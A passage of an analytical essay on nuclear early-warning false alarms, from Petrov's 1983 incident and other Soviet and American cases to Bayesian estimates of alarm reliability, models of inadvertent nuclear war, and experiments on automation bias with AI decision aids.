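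The picture was therefore the only direct evidence against the alarm. Petrov's other reasons for doubting it were his judgments about American strategy and his own equipment, and he never claimed to be certain. He told the BBC that he had put the odds at 50-50, and gave Shuster the same figure for *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017).

### What he reported, and to whom

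Libak's interview gives the fullest sequence of calls. After the fifth launch, Petrov used an encrypted line to call the duty officer at the command post of the whole warning system, about 100 kilometres away. That officer had received the alarm automatically and told him, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job." After making his judgment, Petrov called the same post again and reported a false alarm. In the BBC interview, he reported a system malfunction to the duty officer at army headquarters, and in Shuster's, he told his commanders that the alarm was false. The interviews describe the recipient slightly differently, but in all three he made the report.

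Even so, the popular version is that Petrov kept the alarm to himself. According to the same BBC article, he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, which was "a dereliction of duty". PBS writes that he refused to pass the alert on, and the Arms Control Association writes that he later described himself as having defied standard military protocol. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", although Podvig was one of the three co-authors.

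Part of the confusion may come from the word "report". Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain of command. In context he seems to mean a report confirming the attack, which he never sent, but a reader could easily think he told nobody anything.

The best argument against the popular version is that Petrov had no way to withhold the alarm. Podvig concludes that it went up automatically from Serpukhov-15 and apparently reached the General Staff, with Petrov's assessment following by the same route. Forden and colleagues had noticed a sign of this in 2000, because in Petrov's later account the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity website that gives few sources, instead states that the satellite data reached the warning system's own command post but that no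 false warning went out to recipients beyond it. The disagreement affects how close the alarm came to the leadership, but it hardly matters for judging Petrov's conduct, because in both accounts the next post up already had the data.

The investigation also suggests that procedure did not require Petrov to pass on the warning. The defence minister ordered an inquiry, and Petrov believed that its members wanted a scapegoat for the system's faults. If he had withheld a required warning of nuclear attack, they could easily have blamed him for that. Instead, they reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly.

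Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts, and that the people who saw no missiles were only a support service. If he remembered the rule correctly, he reached his verdict on grounds the rules did not allow, although he reported it to the right person in good time. Podvig's account makes this less clear because it describes the visual check as an ordinary part of the crew's work. Petrov did not miss a deadline either. Libak gives the crew eight to ten minutes to decide, while Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long they could think.

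On the available evidence, Petrov's job was to give an assessment, and he gave one that disagreed with the computer's. He told Shuster that talk of heroism was "nonsense" because he had just been doing his job. But *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes Podvig as saying that it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was fiercely proud of.

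Nearly all of this comes from Petrov himself, in interviews given 15 to 32 years after the event, and the interviews do not always match. In Libak's account, the map showed the first launch at a base on the American east coast rather than in Montana. Petrov told Libak that he was standing in for a friend, while Russia Matters describes such shifts as a regular part of his work. Several of the accounts that seem to support each other go back to Hoffman's interviews with him. The main independent confirmation is the memoir of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and made the incident public in the early 1990s. It confirms that the alarm happened and that a commission investigated it, but does not confirm each telephone call.

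### Whether he prevented a war

The popular version also holds that the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the climate of 1983. The most serious support for this view comes from Blair (2014), who wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. In an interview quoted in *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov, he also described the Soviet system of 1983 as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it".

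Podvig disagrees on almost every step, and told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." He finds no evidence that any higher command post was ready to accept the alarm as a real attack, or that the General Staff was considering action. Petrov's report helped, but Podvig thinks others in the chain of command would probably have recognised the error without it. If they had not, the most they could have done on the alarm alone was send the preliminary command, which did not launch any missiles, and wait for explosions on Soviet soil.

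Much depends on whether Podvig or Blair is right about the Soviet posture. Podvig makes the more detailed case, explaining why the Soviets chose their posture and describing the command sequence that followed from it. But he relies largely on interviews and a book by Valery Yarynich, and he accepts that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning. Forden and colleagues thought it unclear what launch authority arrangements were in force at the time. In January 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that any decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems, including radar. *Skepticism* accepts this as the standard protocol but argues that frightened leaders might have ignored it in 1983.

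Soviet commanders might have launched if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, but that seems improbable. They would have had to act on a warning of five missiles from a satellite system less than a year in service, before radar could confirm or refute it. A mistaken confirmation could still have done harm short of war, since it might have led them to raise the readiness of their forces during a very tense autumn.

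Luckily, the reflections produced only a few false missiles. PBS suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if there had been hundreds. Podvig's account of the Soviet posture implies that it would still have waited for explosions. Even so, Petrov would have lost one of his main reasons for doubt. The false attack on NORAD's displays in November 1979 was massive, so an operator who expected real attacks to be massive could not have dismissed it for being too small.

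### Test data, the sun and a border drawn too roughly

Earlier alarms that did reach the top give some support to Podvig's confidence in the higher command posts. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the east of the country. The unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration, without telling the division or the army above it. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to all the higher command posts, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command post cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* places the site at Irkutsk and dates the simulator run to preparations for the visit rather than the visit itself.

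The army's command post made the right assessment, and nobody started the launch procedure. But seven minutes is about the most that an American President would have had for a decision, so a country that launched on warning might have been close to acting by then. In this case, a departure from procedure caused the false alarm. The commander skipped a notification that would have let every other post dismiss the data at once, as NORAD's advance notice did during its test in March 1980.

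A similar incident occurred in March 1979. The system's calibration used the trajectory of an American missile flying from its base to a Soviet city. According to the GlobalSecurity list, a crew checking the program on a reserve computer switched it to combat mode without confirmation that the test trajectory had been disconnected. The system processed the missile as real, but the launch procedure again did not start.

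The same list has several alarms that Podvig does not describe, and it needs some care for that reason:

- On 30 July 1978 a radar detected a real Chinese test missile heading for a desert in western China. To save computer memory, the programmers had stored only a rough version of the border, and the program announced an attack. It corrected itself after 25 seconds.
- In 1980 and 1982 interference from the sun set off warnings at radar sites, and in 1981 a Soviet research satellite did the same.
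- In September 1985 a radar gave warning of a Soviet test missile flying at an abnormal height, because the routine that should have recognised it as Soviet did not work.
- In 2012 and 2015 false information went out because programs or crews at different sites were not working together properly. One general partly blamed the 2012 case on a reorganisation that had split up the command.

If the list is right, connecting more sites and programs created new kinds of failure. This is a reason to be cautious about AI software that combines many feeds, although the list does not record how crews handled most of these alarms.

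### The order that almost everyone ignored

A little-known case from the mid-1970s, which Podvig takes from Yarynich's book, is in some ways more striking than Petrov's. A technical malfunction generated an automatic order for the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. The order reached about thirty command centres, from the central command post down to the divisions. One division put its unit on alert. All the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

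The officers in these command centres were professional soldiers whose forces had nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them disobeyed. This gives some reason to doubt what Petrov told the BBC, that his colleagues were professional soldiers taught to obey and would have raised the alarm in his place. He was less sure when he spoke to Libak, saying it was difficult to know what others would have done.

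It is unclear from Podvig's account how they recognised the mistake. They may have seen something wrong with the order, telephoned each other, or simply found an alert implausible on a quiet day. In the first two cases, they would probably have responded differently to a genuine order. In the third, about twenty-nine out of thirty centres might have ignored a genuine order as well, which would alarm a government that relies on its forces to retaliate.

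### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a path towards the North Pole, and the Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected it. According to PBS, it looked to the radar crew like an American Trident missile on its way to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles would not have helped here, because such an attack would begin with a single missile.

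Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar crew, and perhaps not the early-warning command post either. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from Andøya. The crew appears to have followed procedure by reporting a real object that it could not identify.

Accounts differ on what happened higher up. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. PBS writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack, and a senator called the affair a "hair-trigger war scare" in the Congressional Record (1998). In the Frontline interview *Alexander Pikayev*, the Russian security expert also accepts that Yeltsin used the briefcase, but he considers the episode a success because the system checked the launch and informed the leadership.

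Podvig doubts that the briefcase was in use that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The news agency Interfax wrongly reported early on that Russian defences had shot the missile down, although Russia had no such defences in the region, and withdrew the story within about an hour.

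In PBS's *Russian Roulette*, Blair takes a position between these. He says that the strategic forces received some orders to raise readiness, but that commanders did not take the steps they would have been expected to take if they believed an attack was underway, such as moving mobile missiles out of their garages or loading warheads onto bombers. Even the PBS account that describes Russia as "poised" to launch says that Russian satellites must have shown no attack coming from the American missile fields. No account reports that anyone sent the preliminary command. The event was a serious failure of communication, but the evidence that it nearly caused a launch is poor.

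### Sorting the record

The table sorts the cases from both countries by what the officers did.

| Act | American cases | Soviet and Russian cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting a dissenting assessment | November 1979; 3 and 6 June 1980 | January 1978; September 1983 |
| Delaying past a deadline | None confirmed; Blair's story of a punished crew would belong here | None known |
| Withholding a required report | Mount Hebo, October 1979, if Odom had the rules right | None known; the popular version of September 1983 would belong here |
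| Refusing an order or standing instruction | Possibly 28 May 1980 | The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s |

In most of the well-documented cases, crews voiced their doubts through the designated channel. Only two departures from procedure look reasonably solid, and each rests on a single account. One is the call that the Pentagon's duty officer didn't make in October 1979, and the other is the alert order that the Soviet missile commanders ignored.

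The table leaves out several cases because the officers followed procedure. The Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers twice in June 1980, the Olenegorsk crew reported the Norwegian rocket, and one Soviet division went on alert in the 1970s. Obedience in the lower posts did not lead to disaster in these cases either, because other people still had to make further decisions before anyone could launch.

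### No real attack in the record

Every alarm in this history was false, so any operator who doubted one was right, whether the doubt was shrewd, lucky or automatic.

Suppose a crew rejects a false alarm with probability *d* and a true warning with probability *m*. A good crew has a high *d* and a low *m*. If the crew faces *n* independent alarms, all false, and rejects *k* of them, the probability of any particular sequence of its answers is *d*^*k* × (1 − *d*)^(*n* − *k*). This probability does not depend on *m*, so however many false alarms the record contains, it would look the same whether the crew would recognise every real attack or dismiss every one.

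The way cases become public also makes departing from procedure look better. Petrov received international awards and gave interviews for years. Published accounts include no interview with the commander of the one division that obeyed the mistaken order, and an officer who followed the rules through a false alarm attracts little attention. The record also understates the danger of believing alarms, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, we would not have a record of it.

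The nearest thing to a test of how crews would respond to a real attack comes from real launches that were not attacks. American crews tracked the Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands in March 1980, and the Russian crew tracked the Norwegian rocket in 1995. In both cases, the crews took what they saw seriously and reported it up the chain of command. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that years of false alarms had not taught them to dismiss every warning. But these are only two cases, and an operator who accepts that a missile is in the air may still refuse to believe that a war has begun.

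Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm differ in whether he would also have had them during a real attack. A real launch should have left a trail on the monitors, so he probably would not have seen an empty picture in a real attack. He would still have believed that the Americans would not attack out of the blue, and he would still have had a low opinion of the new and faulty system. An operator who relied only on reasons like these last two would have rejected a real surprise attack just as confidently.

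Developers who train or test a decision aid on past alarms will face the same problem, because a program that labelled every alarm false would be right every time. Simulated attacks only partly solve this. Crews who know an attack is simulated have no reason to doubt the alarm as they would a real one, and hiding the simulation from them risks another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

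## How likely an alarm is to be true, and what doubting it costs

How likely an alarm is to be true depends on how well the system detects attacks, how often it gives false alarms, and the base rate, meaning how probable an attack was before the alarm. An operator cannot infer this likelihood from the public record alone, in which every alarm was false. Engineers can estimate the detection and false alarm rates from tests and operating records, but the base rate is mostly guesswork, and it may differ by a factor of thousands between a quiet year and a week of crisis.

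### Bayes' rule for an alarm

Take a window of ten minutes, roughly the time a crew and its commanders have to assess an intercontinental attack. Let *a* be the probability that an attack begins in that window, *h* the probability that the system detects an attack, and *f* the probability that it gives a false alarm in a window without one. A true alarm then has probability *a* × *h*, and a false alarm has probability (1 − *a*) × *f*. The probability that an alarm is true is the first figure as a share of the two together:

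P(attack | alarm) = *a* × *h* / [*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use as odds, which come from dividing the probability of a true alarm by that of a false one:

odds that the alarm is true = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [*h* / *f*]

The first bracket is the odds of an attack before the alarm, and the second is the alarm's likelihood ratio.

The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one serious false alarm a year, both in peacetime and in a crisis.

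| | Peacetime | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of attack | 1 in 1,000 over a year | 1 in 10 over a week |
| Ten-minute windows in that period | 52,560 | 1,008 |
| Chance that an attack begins in a given window | about 1 in 53 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a given window | 1 in 52,560 | 1 in 52,560 |
| Odds that an alarm is true | about 1 to 1,000 | about 5.2 to 1 |
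| Probability that an alarm is true | about 0.1 percent | about 84 percent |

The peacetime alarm is strong evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 52,000, but it is still almost certainly false because an attack in those particular ten minutes was so improbable beforehand. A longer window would hardly change this, since it raises the chances of an attack and of a false alarm in the same proportion. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes the same problem with threat detectors in general, some of which score well on both detection and false alarms and still "cry wolf" to their operators.

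*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that such probabilities rest on very little evidence and are uncertain. In peacetime this uncertainty matters little. If the yearly risk of attack were anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, an alarm would be true between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time, so the operator should doubt it in any case. The uncertainty matters much more in a crisis, when an alarm would be true 34 percent of the time if the weekly risk were 1 percent, and 94 percent of the time if it were 30 percent.

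Historical wars offer one way to estimate the base rate, though not a very good one. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe used a dataset of wars since 1816 to estimate a probability of about 0.088 that somebody will attack NATO in a given year. Using that figure in the peacetime example would raise the probability that an alarm is true to about 8 percent. But the estimate covers wars of every size, and few of them would open with a missile strike on North America.

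Operators already reason about base rates informally. Podvig thinks Soviet personnel could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. That reasoning was sound when there was no crisis, but during a crisis the same expectation is a reason to believe the alarm.

### When a second sensor agrees

Suppose a satellite reports an attack, and a radar that detects 95 percent of real attacks then reports it too. If the radar fails independently of the satellite and repeats 1 in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms, its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. If a shared fault makes the radar repeat half of the satellite's false alarms, the ratio is only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9.

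| Evidence | True in peacetime | True in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite alone | 0.1 percent | 84 percent |
| Radar agrees, independent failures | 48 percent | 99.98 percent |
| Radar agrees, shared fault | 0.2 percent | 91 percent |
| Radar should see the attack but does not, independent failures | 0.005 percent | 21 percent |

So even when two independent sensors agree, a peacetime alarm is about as likely to be false as true. With the shared fault, the second sensor's report adds almost no evidence that the alarm is true.

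Even a much rarer shared fault would cause most of the drop in how likely an alarm is to be true. If just 1 percent of the satellite's false alarms came from a fault that also affected the radar, the peacetime probability would fall from 48 percent to about 8 percent. Experience could hardly rule out such a fault, because with one serious false alarm a year, it would appear about once a century. Engineers would have to look for it in the design by tracing which computers, communication lines and programs the two sensors share.

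Fusion software can become one of those common parts. If a single program processes both feeds, one error in it can produce two reports that seem to confirm each other, much as NORAD's test data appeared at four command posts in November 1979. In a fictional scenario in War on the Rocks, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, and new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. The operator suspects an error but has no separate evidence to check.

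Waiting for the second sensor also leaves leaders less time to decide. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model wars that start because one side wrongly believes it is under attack. Their *Appendix and Supplement* gives the most likely decision times. Against an intercontinental missile, American leaders have about 20 minutes if one type of sensor is enough and 15 if they wait for two. For Russia the figures are 16 and 11. Against a submarine-launched missile, American leaders have just over three minutes with one type of sensor and effectively none with two, while Russian leaders have none either way. Barrett and colleagues call the two-sensor rule "launch under attack", but both rules count as launch on warning here because they allow a launch before any explosion.

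### Counting a crisis as a sensor

In a passage of *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* that Barrett and colleagues quote, Blair (1993) wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a warning from a single sensor could be enough to reach high confidence.

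On the illustrative figures, this rule is less reckless than it sounds, because the move from peacetime to crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 5,200, more than an independent radar report does. But a crisis lasts for weeks, so every false alarm in that time starts with one of its two confirmations already in place. False alarms may also become more common when forces on both sides are moving and exercising. If they became ten times as frequent, an alarm in the crisis example would be true 34 percent of the time instead of 84 percent.

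Leaders could also count the crisis twice, if NORAD raises its confidence because of the crisis and the President then gives the warning extra weight for the same reason. In the example, this would raise 84 percent to more than 99.99 percent. A decision aid that included the political situation in its score would make the same mistake more likely, unless it also showed the operator what the sensor data alone indicated.

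Blair reported a second rule that makes this worse. NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a crisis it would treat a sensor lost to presumed hostile action as a positive indication of attack. Together the two rules would allow a crisis and a broken sensor to produce a high-confidence warning without any sign of a missile. In *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, Blair and Steinbruner (1991) criticized governments more generally for applying the safety standards for rare disasters to peacetime operations but not to an advanced crisis.

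### If AI cuts false alarms tenfold

Now suppose that AI reduces serious false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, without missing more attacks. A satellite alarm would then be true about 1 percent of the time in peacetime and 98 percent of the time in the crisis. This is an improvement, but about 99 in 100 peacetime alarms would still be false. Operators would also see false alarms so rarely that they would get little practice in recognising them.

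Better analysis of the data, or a new sensor, can make both mistaken launches and failures to answer a real attack less likely. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, held that reducing the first error always increases the second, but that is true only when designers can change nothing except the alarm threshold.

An operator would struggle to distinguish the two kinds of improvement. If the program achieved its tenfold reduction by raising the threshold until it detected only 90 percent of attacks, a peacetime alarm would still be true about 1 percent of the time. The system would also miss ten times as many attacks, but nobody would notice, because there have been none. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that greater reliance on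 AI may increase the risks from both kinds of error, and that too few nuclear crises have occurred to supply good training data.

Fewer false alarms might make people more likely to believe true ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Trained crews differ from households deciding whether to take shelter, but false alarms probably make them doubt warnings too.

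### When rejecting an alarm pays

So far the calculation concerns only what to believe. Whether to act also depends on what each mistake costs.

We can compare a rule of acting on every alarm with one that lets an operator reject some. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are false. The operator rejects a share *s* of the false alarms (*d* in the earlier formula) and a share *m* of the true ones. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a true one, each measured against the right response.

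Acting on every alarm costs *q* × *F* per alarm on average. If the operator may reject alarms, the average cost is *q* × (1 − *s*) × *F* for the false alarms that still get through, plus (1 − *q*) × *m* × *M* for the true ones the operator rejects. The second rule is cheaper when:

*q* × *s* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *m* × *M*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *m* × *F* separates the operator's skill from everything else:

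*s* / *m* > [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × [*M* / *F*]

The left side is the rate at which the operator rejects false alarms divided by the rate at which they reject true ones. An operator who rejected alarms by tossing a coin would score 1. The right side is the odds that an alarm is true, multiplied by the cost ratio. Standley and colleagues use the same kind of test in reverse, to decide when evidence is strong enough to treat an attack as real.

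The next table gives the lowest *s* / *m* at which rejection pays, for an alarm from the satellite alone.

| Cost of missing a true alarm ÷ cost of acting on a false one | Peacetime | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 52,000 |

An operator who rejects 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of true ones has a score of 9. In peacetime, this operator's rejections reduce expected harm unless missing a true alarm is more than about 9,000 times as harmful as acting on a false one. In the crisis, that threshold falls to about 1.7 times.

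Nobody knows any real operator's score, because there has been no attack from which to estimate *m*. In peacetime this is acceptable for many decisions, because even an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score high enough to pass. In a crisis, not knowing the score is a serious objection to relying on an operator's rejection alone.

### Reporting, raising the alert and launching

The cost ratio depends on what the operator or leader would be declining to do.

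Reporting a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a routine conference call. If an operator fails to report a real attack, leaders might not learn of it until the warheads explode. If that failure is 10,000 times as harmful as a false report, then to justify withholding reports an operator needs a score of 10 in peacetime and 52,000 in the crisis, which nobody could demonstrate. Reporting the alarm together with the doubt avoids most of the harm from both mistakes.

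Operators can also wait briefly before reporting, which is a middle course between reporting an alarm at once and dismissing it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must either warn of an attack now or wait until more is known, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. For a missile warning crew, waiting a minute is worthwhile if a decisive check will finish in that time and leaders can spare the minute. They probably can't if the missile was launched from a submarine.

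Raising the alert is harder to judge. On a quiet night, sending crews to their bombers by mistake wastes fuel and sleep, while leaving them in bed during a real attack could mean losing the aircraft. This is the best defence of the Strategic Air Command's standing instruction in 1980. In a crisis, a mistaken alert is more dangerous because the other side may see the bombers moving and raise its own alert. Leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack would be no less damaging, though. The higher base rate of real attacks in a crisis therefore favours raising the alert, even as the greater harm from a false alarm favours waiting.

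The leader decides whether to launch, and launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake. Setting *s* and *m* both to 1 gives the policy of never launching on an alarm. In the crisis example, this policy is better if missing a true alarm does less than about 19 percent of the harm of a mistaken launch. So a leader who is 84 percent sure of an attack may still do better to wait.

A confirming radar lowers that threshold to about 10 percent if the sensors share the fault described above, and to about 0.02 percent if they are independent. At 0.02 percent, even a modest loss from waiting could seem to justify a launch, but the leader would be risking nuclear war on the assumption that no fault had affected both sensors.

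### What waiting costs under each posture

Launching does not stop the missiles already on their way. It might destroy some that the attacker has held back, but a state that doubts a true warning mainly loses its ability to retaliate. How much of that ability it loses depends on its forces.

A state with enough submarines at sea can lose all its silos and still strike back. If it doubts a true warning, it may lose its land-based missiles, its bombers and the chance to move its leaders to safety, but none of these heavy losses forces it to launch before the first explosion. The Soviet Union had much the same freedom to wait because it was prepared to accept large losses. Podvig explains that its forces were therefore not under "use them or lose them" pressure.

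Time matters more under a launch-under-attack policy. The Soviet Union strengthened its silos so that missiles could still launch after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. But the leaders had to be alive to send the preliminary command. If they dismissed a true warning and the first explosions killed them, the reserve command post might never receive authority to order a launch. Sending the command on a false alarm was also much less harmful than launching on one. An operator therefore needs stronger grounds for doubting an alarm at that step than at the launch decision.

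Waiting is riskiest for a state that relies on vulnerable silos and has few weapons elsewhere, because if the attack is real, it may have little left to retaliate with. Command posts can be as vulnerable as missiles, and governments have tried to protect against their loss in other ways. Blair notes that successive American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. This makes waiting less risky, since retaliation no longer depends on the President surviving, but it also means more people could launch by mistake.

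Defenders of launch on warning also argue that it makes an attack less likely. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, treats the dispute as a tension between the risks of deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), sees no appreciable security benefit in keeping missiles ready for rapid launch.

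Suppose launch on warning deters enough attacks to halve the peacetime risk in the example, from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. It then prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average. With one serious false alarm a year, it would prevent more wars than it caused only if leaders launched on fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those alarms. They may well be that cautious, but an attacker who knew this would have less reason to be deterred.

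AI could affect a state's choice of launch posture as well as the quality of its warning. Su and colleagues suggest that a state afraid of falling behind in AI might adopt launch on warning to protect its deterrent. Its operators might then have a more accurate aid but far less room to doubt an alarm.

### Published models of inadvertent war

The early models mostly estimated how often a false alarm would outlast the time available to check it. Marsh reviewed several and objected that they were too mechanical and left out the people who make the decisions. Bereanu's model linked the American and Soviet warning and launch systems so that an alarm in one automatically set off the next. Sennott and Crissey's model treated retaliation as automatic if a false alarm lasted past the point at which missiles had to be used or lost.

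The most alarming estimate comes from *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986), which concluded that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The result depends heavily on missile flight times, as a rough calculation with later inputs from Barrett and colleagues shows. They assume that the time needed to resolve a conference on a possible threat varies randomly, and that its average is most likely 3.5 minutes. The probability that a conference is still open after *w* minutes is then *e*^(−*w*/3.5). About 0.3 percent of conferences would run out of time with the 20 minutes available for intercontinental missiles, compared with about 40 percent with the just over three minutes available for submarine missiles. A month-long crisis with twelve conferences would therefore produce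 about five unresolved ones if they all concerned submarine missiles, and probably none if they all concerned intercontinental ones.

Marsh's best objection to Sennott and Crissey's work, which also applies here, is that they counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. The number of conferences had risen partly because of new sensors, more Soviet missile tests and changed rules for calling a conference. In Marsh's own model, accidental war was "not very probable" under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

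In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) calculated both the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond under four launch policies. These probabilities correspond to the two sides of the override condition. A model that counted only accidental launches would always make more doubt look better.

The model by Barrett and colleagues is the most detailed of these. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce an accident. Its simplest branch calculates the yearly rate of mistaken launches by multiplying the yearly rate of false alarms by the probability that one reaches a Missile Attack Conference and the probability that leaders then launch. The main version gives a mean risk of about 2 percent a year and a median of 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would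 never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to about 1 percent.

Crises therefore account for about half the risk in the main version, although on the model's own inputs they take up less than 0.2 percent of the time. Several of those inputs are doubtful:

- **Leaders' willingness to launch.** The model gives leaders on average a one in three chance of launching after a false alarm reaches them in peacetime, and one in two in a crisis. The peacetime figure rests on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his briefcase that day. Oddly, dropping the case would raise the figure to one in two, because the formula starts from ignorance and counts each decision not to launch as reassurance.
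- **Independent false alarms.** The model treats false alarms as random events at a constant rate. The American alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 came close together and apparently from the same equipment.
- **American data.** The model allows either no Threat Assessment Conferences a year or two, from counts for 1977 to 1983, and assumes that the rates have hardly changed since. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s.
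- **Russian procedures.** The model assumes that they work like the American ones. If Podvig is right that Moscow would wait for explosions, much of the Russian share of the risk disappears. If Blair is right that the Soviets adopted launch on warning, it remains.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and put more weight on the ranges than on any single figure. They also checked the model against history, but this is a weak test because 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only a risk above about 8 percent a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later set out 14 ways such a war could begin but did not estimate the total probability. RAND found that the United States appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

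When Barrett and colleagues reduced the rate of false alarms in their model, as AI might do in practice, the risk fell less than proportionally. This is partly an artefact, because with fewer past alarms the model includes less evidence that crews stop false alarms from reaching the top.

More time for checking has a larger effect. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk in the main version would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Faster checking should help in the same way, since the formula for unresolved conferences depends only on the time available divided by the average time needed. An aid that halved the average from 3.5 minutes would reduce the unresolved share of American submarine alarms from about 40 percent to 16 percent. But the model includes no real attacks, so an aid that resolved alarms quickly by dismissing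 true ones would appear just as beneficial.

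## Experiments on following and rejecting machine advice

Researchers have measured how people respond to right and wrong advice from machines, mostly in tasks such as reading medical images, and in one case in an imaginary nuclear crisis. Nobody can measure how readily missile crews would reject a true warning, because no crew has ever received one.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the aid raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the aid anyway. An operator with the weak form would confirm a missile alarm without checking the sensor data, while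 one with the strong form would see no missile in the data and still confirm the alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative.

### A nuclear crisis with a misleading aid

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation is Tao Burga's, which he summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*. It was his undergraduate honours thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, the think tank he later joined. In the experiment, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

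Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments, which they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, but Burga had manipulated them. For one group, the assessments roughly matched the outcome in all four crises. For the other, the aid made one error, rating a plainly low-risk crisis as very high risk. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked reassuring, but the aid put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

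| Group | Chose to launch in the fifth crisis | Head count implied by the percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 8.8 percent | 3 of 34 |
| Aid right in all four earlier crises | 31.4 percent | 11 of 35 |
| Aid wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1 percent | 4 of 44 |

The main result comes from a difference of eight people. A rough 95 percent interval for the increase is 5 to 41 percentage points, so the reliable aid probably made people more willing to launch, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

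How much of this was a mistake is also debatable. The aid used only the 25 indicators that participants could also see, but someone whose aid had been right four times out of four might reasonably think its assessment was better than their own. Burga also acknowledges that he had no comparison group with a human adviser. Participants might have deferred just as much to a person with the same record, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong term.

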